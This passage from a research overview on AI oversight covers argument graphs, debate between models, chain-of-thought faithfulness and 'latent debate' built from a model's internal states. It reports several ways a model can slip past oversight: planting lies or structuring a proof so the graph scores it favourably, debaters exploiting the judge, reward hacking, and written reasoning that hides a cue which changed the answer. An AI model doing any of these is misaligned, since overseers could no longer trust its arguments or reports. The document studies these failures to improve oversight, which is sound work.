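Two lies with middling scores are enough to outweigh a true argument with a high score. The quadratic energy rule is even more vulnerable, and gives 0.80 with three such lies. The original ArgLLMs allow only one supporter and one attacker for each argument, which prevents several lies from adding up, but *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* removes that limit. Even with the limit, a single lie that scored 0.95 would reverse the verdict.

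Good rebuttals would fix the problem. If each of the three false supporters had an attacker at 0.8, each supporter's strength would fall to 0.14 and the claim's to 0.23. But somebody has to write those rebuttals, and the scoring model has to rate them highly. Using several models may help. Vasileiou and colleagues describe MArgE, which combines arguments from different models so that one model's made-up arguments count for less.

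With an obfuscated argument, the result depends on how the model draws the graph. A proof might have 20 steps, all necessary, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right. If the model enters the steps as 20 supporters scored 0.95, their combined support is almost exactly 1, because DF-QuAD treats them as 20 separate reasons. If it enters the whole proof as one supporter, with 20 attackers scored 0.05 ("step 7 may be wrong"), the proof's strength falls from 1 to 0.36, which is also the probability that all 20 steps are right if they are independent. DF-QuAD can therefore handle the doubt correctly, but a dishonest model would choose the first graph.

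Li and colleagues' test would flag this proof, since one false step out of 20 overturns it. A similar test could probably check argument graphs. The graph adds to a debate a record that people can correct later. Setting two of the three false supporters to 0 would reverse the verdict at once, whereas a judge would have to reconsider the whole debate.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

People seem to benefit from hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements on unfamiliar scientific subjects, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and choose again. Their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent. It didn't improve when people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85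 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain part of this. In the study, one model answered coding and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, which fits the finding that deeper graphs don't make ArgLLMs more accurate. The need for checking is a problem for argument graphs because DF-QuAD can't check anything, so the scoring model would have to.

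Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, dropped the contest altogether. They took 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. Instead of defending fixed positions, the models looked for the crux of their disagreement and could change their minds. A much weaker model then gave the final answer:

| Method | Average accuracy |
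|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| Resolving the disagreement | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models alone | 64.6% |

Resolving the disagreement easily beat debate, but always trusting the stronger model would have done slightly better. The judge also contributed very little, because the two models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases and the judge almost always accepted what they agreed on. Debate did better with stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, so the method offers little protection against a model that lies persuasively.

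Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Kenton and others found that this training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score it. Carro and colleagues also cite work by Wells and others in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Reading a model's chain of thought would be a simpler way to oversee it, but the text may leave out what produced the answer. The ArgEval paper cites Chen and others (2025), who found that written reasoning can fail to mention factors that affect a model's output, and Barez and others (2025), who concluded that such reasoning isn't enough to make a model interpretable.

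One way to look for such omissions is to ask a model the same multiple-choice chemistry question twice, the second time with a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C but its reasoning discusses only the chemistry, the reasoning has left out the note. The scores in an argument graph could hide the note's influence in the same way.

### Latent debate

Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, ignore what the model writes and build a graph from its internal states instead. Their method covers questions with a true-or-false answer:

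1. **Read the states.** Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token. The method takes the last five or six tokens of the prompt and uses a tool called the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to a middle layer. This shows whether the model would lean towards "True" or "False" if it stopped there.
2. **Turn them into arguments.** Each reading becomes an argument with an initial strength between −1 (False) and 1 (True), scaled by how much the token matters to the sentence. Six tokens in a model with 32 layers give 186 arguments, because the method leaves out the last layer.
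3. **Connect them.** Arguments in the same layer form a chain from left to right, and the last argument in each layer feeds into the last one in the next. Two connected arguments support each other if they lean the same way, and otherwise one attacks the other.
4. **Compute the verdict.** If E is the total strength of the arguments feeding into another, then

final strength = tanh(E) + initial strength × (1 − tanh|E|),

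where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For example, an argument at −0.2 that receives 0.5 ends at 0.46 − 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.35, so it switches from False to True. The sign of the last argument in the top layer gives the verdict.

The table shows how often each method gave the same answer as the model itself, averaged over six sets of 500 questions:

| Model | Average of the readings | Majority vote | Latent debate |
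|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 80.0% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.8% | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Llama-13B | 90.0% | 87.9% | 96.6% |

Chen, Yin and Toni acknowledge that latent debate has no significant advantage in faithfulness over simpler methods, such as examining one layer at a time. By "faithfulness" they mainly mean that the graph gives the same answers as the model. This is a weaker test than showing that the graph reflects how the model computed those answers.

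They also trained a classifier on features of the graph to detect hallucinations, meaning answers that contradict known facts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82, the same as an earlier method that uses internal states directly. The most useful sign of a hallucination was disagreement among the initial readings, especially in the middle layers. This sign has little to do with argumentation, since those readings exist before the method draws any attacks or supports. The number of attacks scored only 0.58 by itself.

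### Comparison with mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the computations inside a network. A researcher might propose that certain units detect a city's country, then alter those units and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Latent debate borrows the logit lens from this field, but the connections between its arguments are part of the method's design rather than something found in the network.

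In a language model, each token's state feeds into that token's state in the next layer. When the team added these links to the graph, its agreement with the model fell from 84 to 59 per cent, and with many more links it fell to 48 per cent. Making the graph more like the model's internal connections therefore made it worse at predicting the model's answers. Replacing the logit lens with a version trained to match the final layer raised agreement from 87 to 93 per cent on three sets of questions, but made the hallucination detector much worse.

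Latent debate is easier to read than a circuit of units, and it may be useful for flagging possible problems. It can't be contested the way an ArgLLM can, because changing an argument in the graph has no effect on the model.

### Who uses these methods

Debate has clear support from frontier laboratories and at least one government institute. OpenAI produced the original proposal. Google DeepMind researcher Jonah Brown-Cohen worked on both newer protocols, and Irving did his part of the prover-estimator work at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which presents the paper on its website. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described human-moderated debate between AIs as "the main agenda" of his work on the problem and credited a collaborator at Anthropic. This is evidence of research, but it doesn't establish that any laboratory relies on debate to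 train or approve its released models.

There is much less evidence that argument graphs have reached these organisations. None of the debate protocols above uses a gradual semantics, and Li and colleagues cite nothing from computational argumentation. A laboratory could be using argument graphs without saying so publicly, but most of the visible work comes from universities. Public research funders paid for part of the work on latent debate, including through NeSyDebates, a British grant to Toni.
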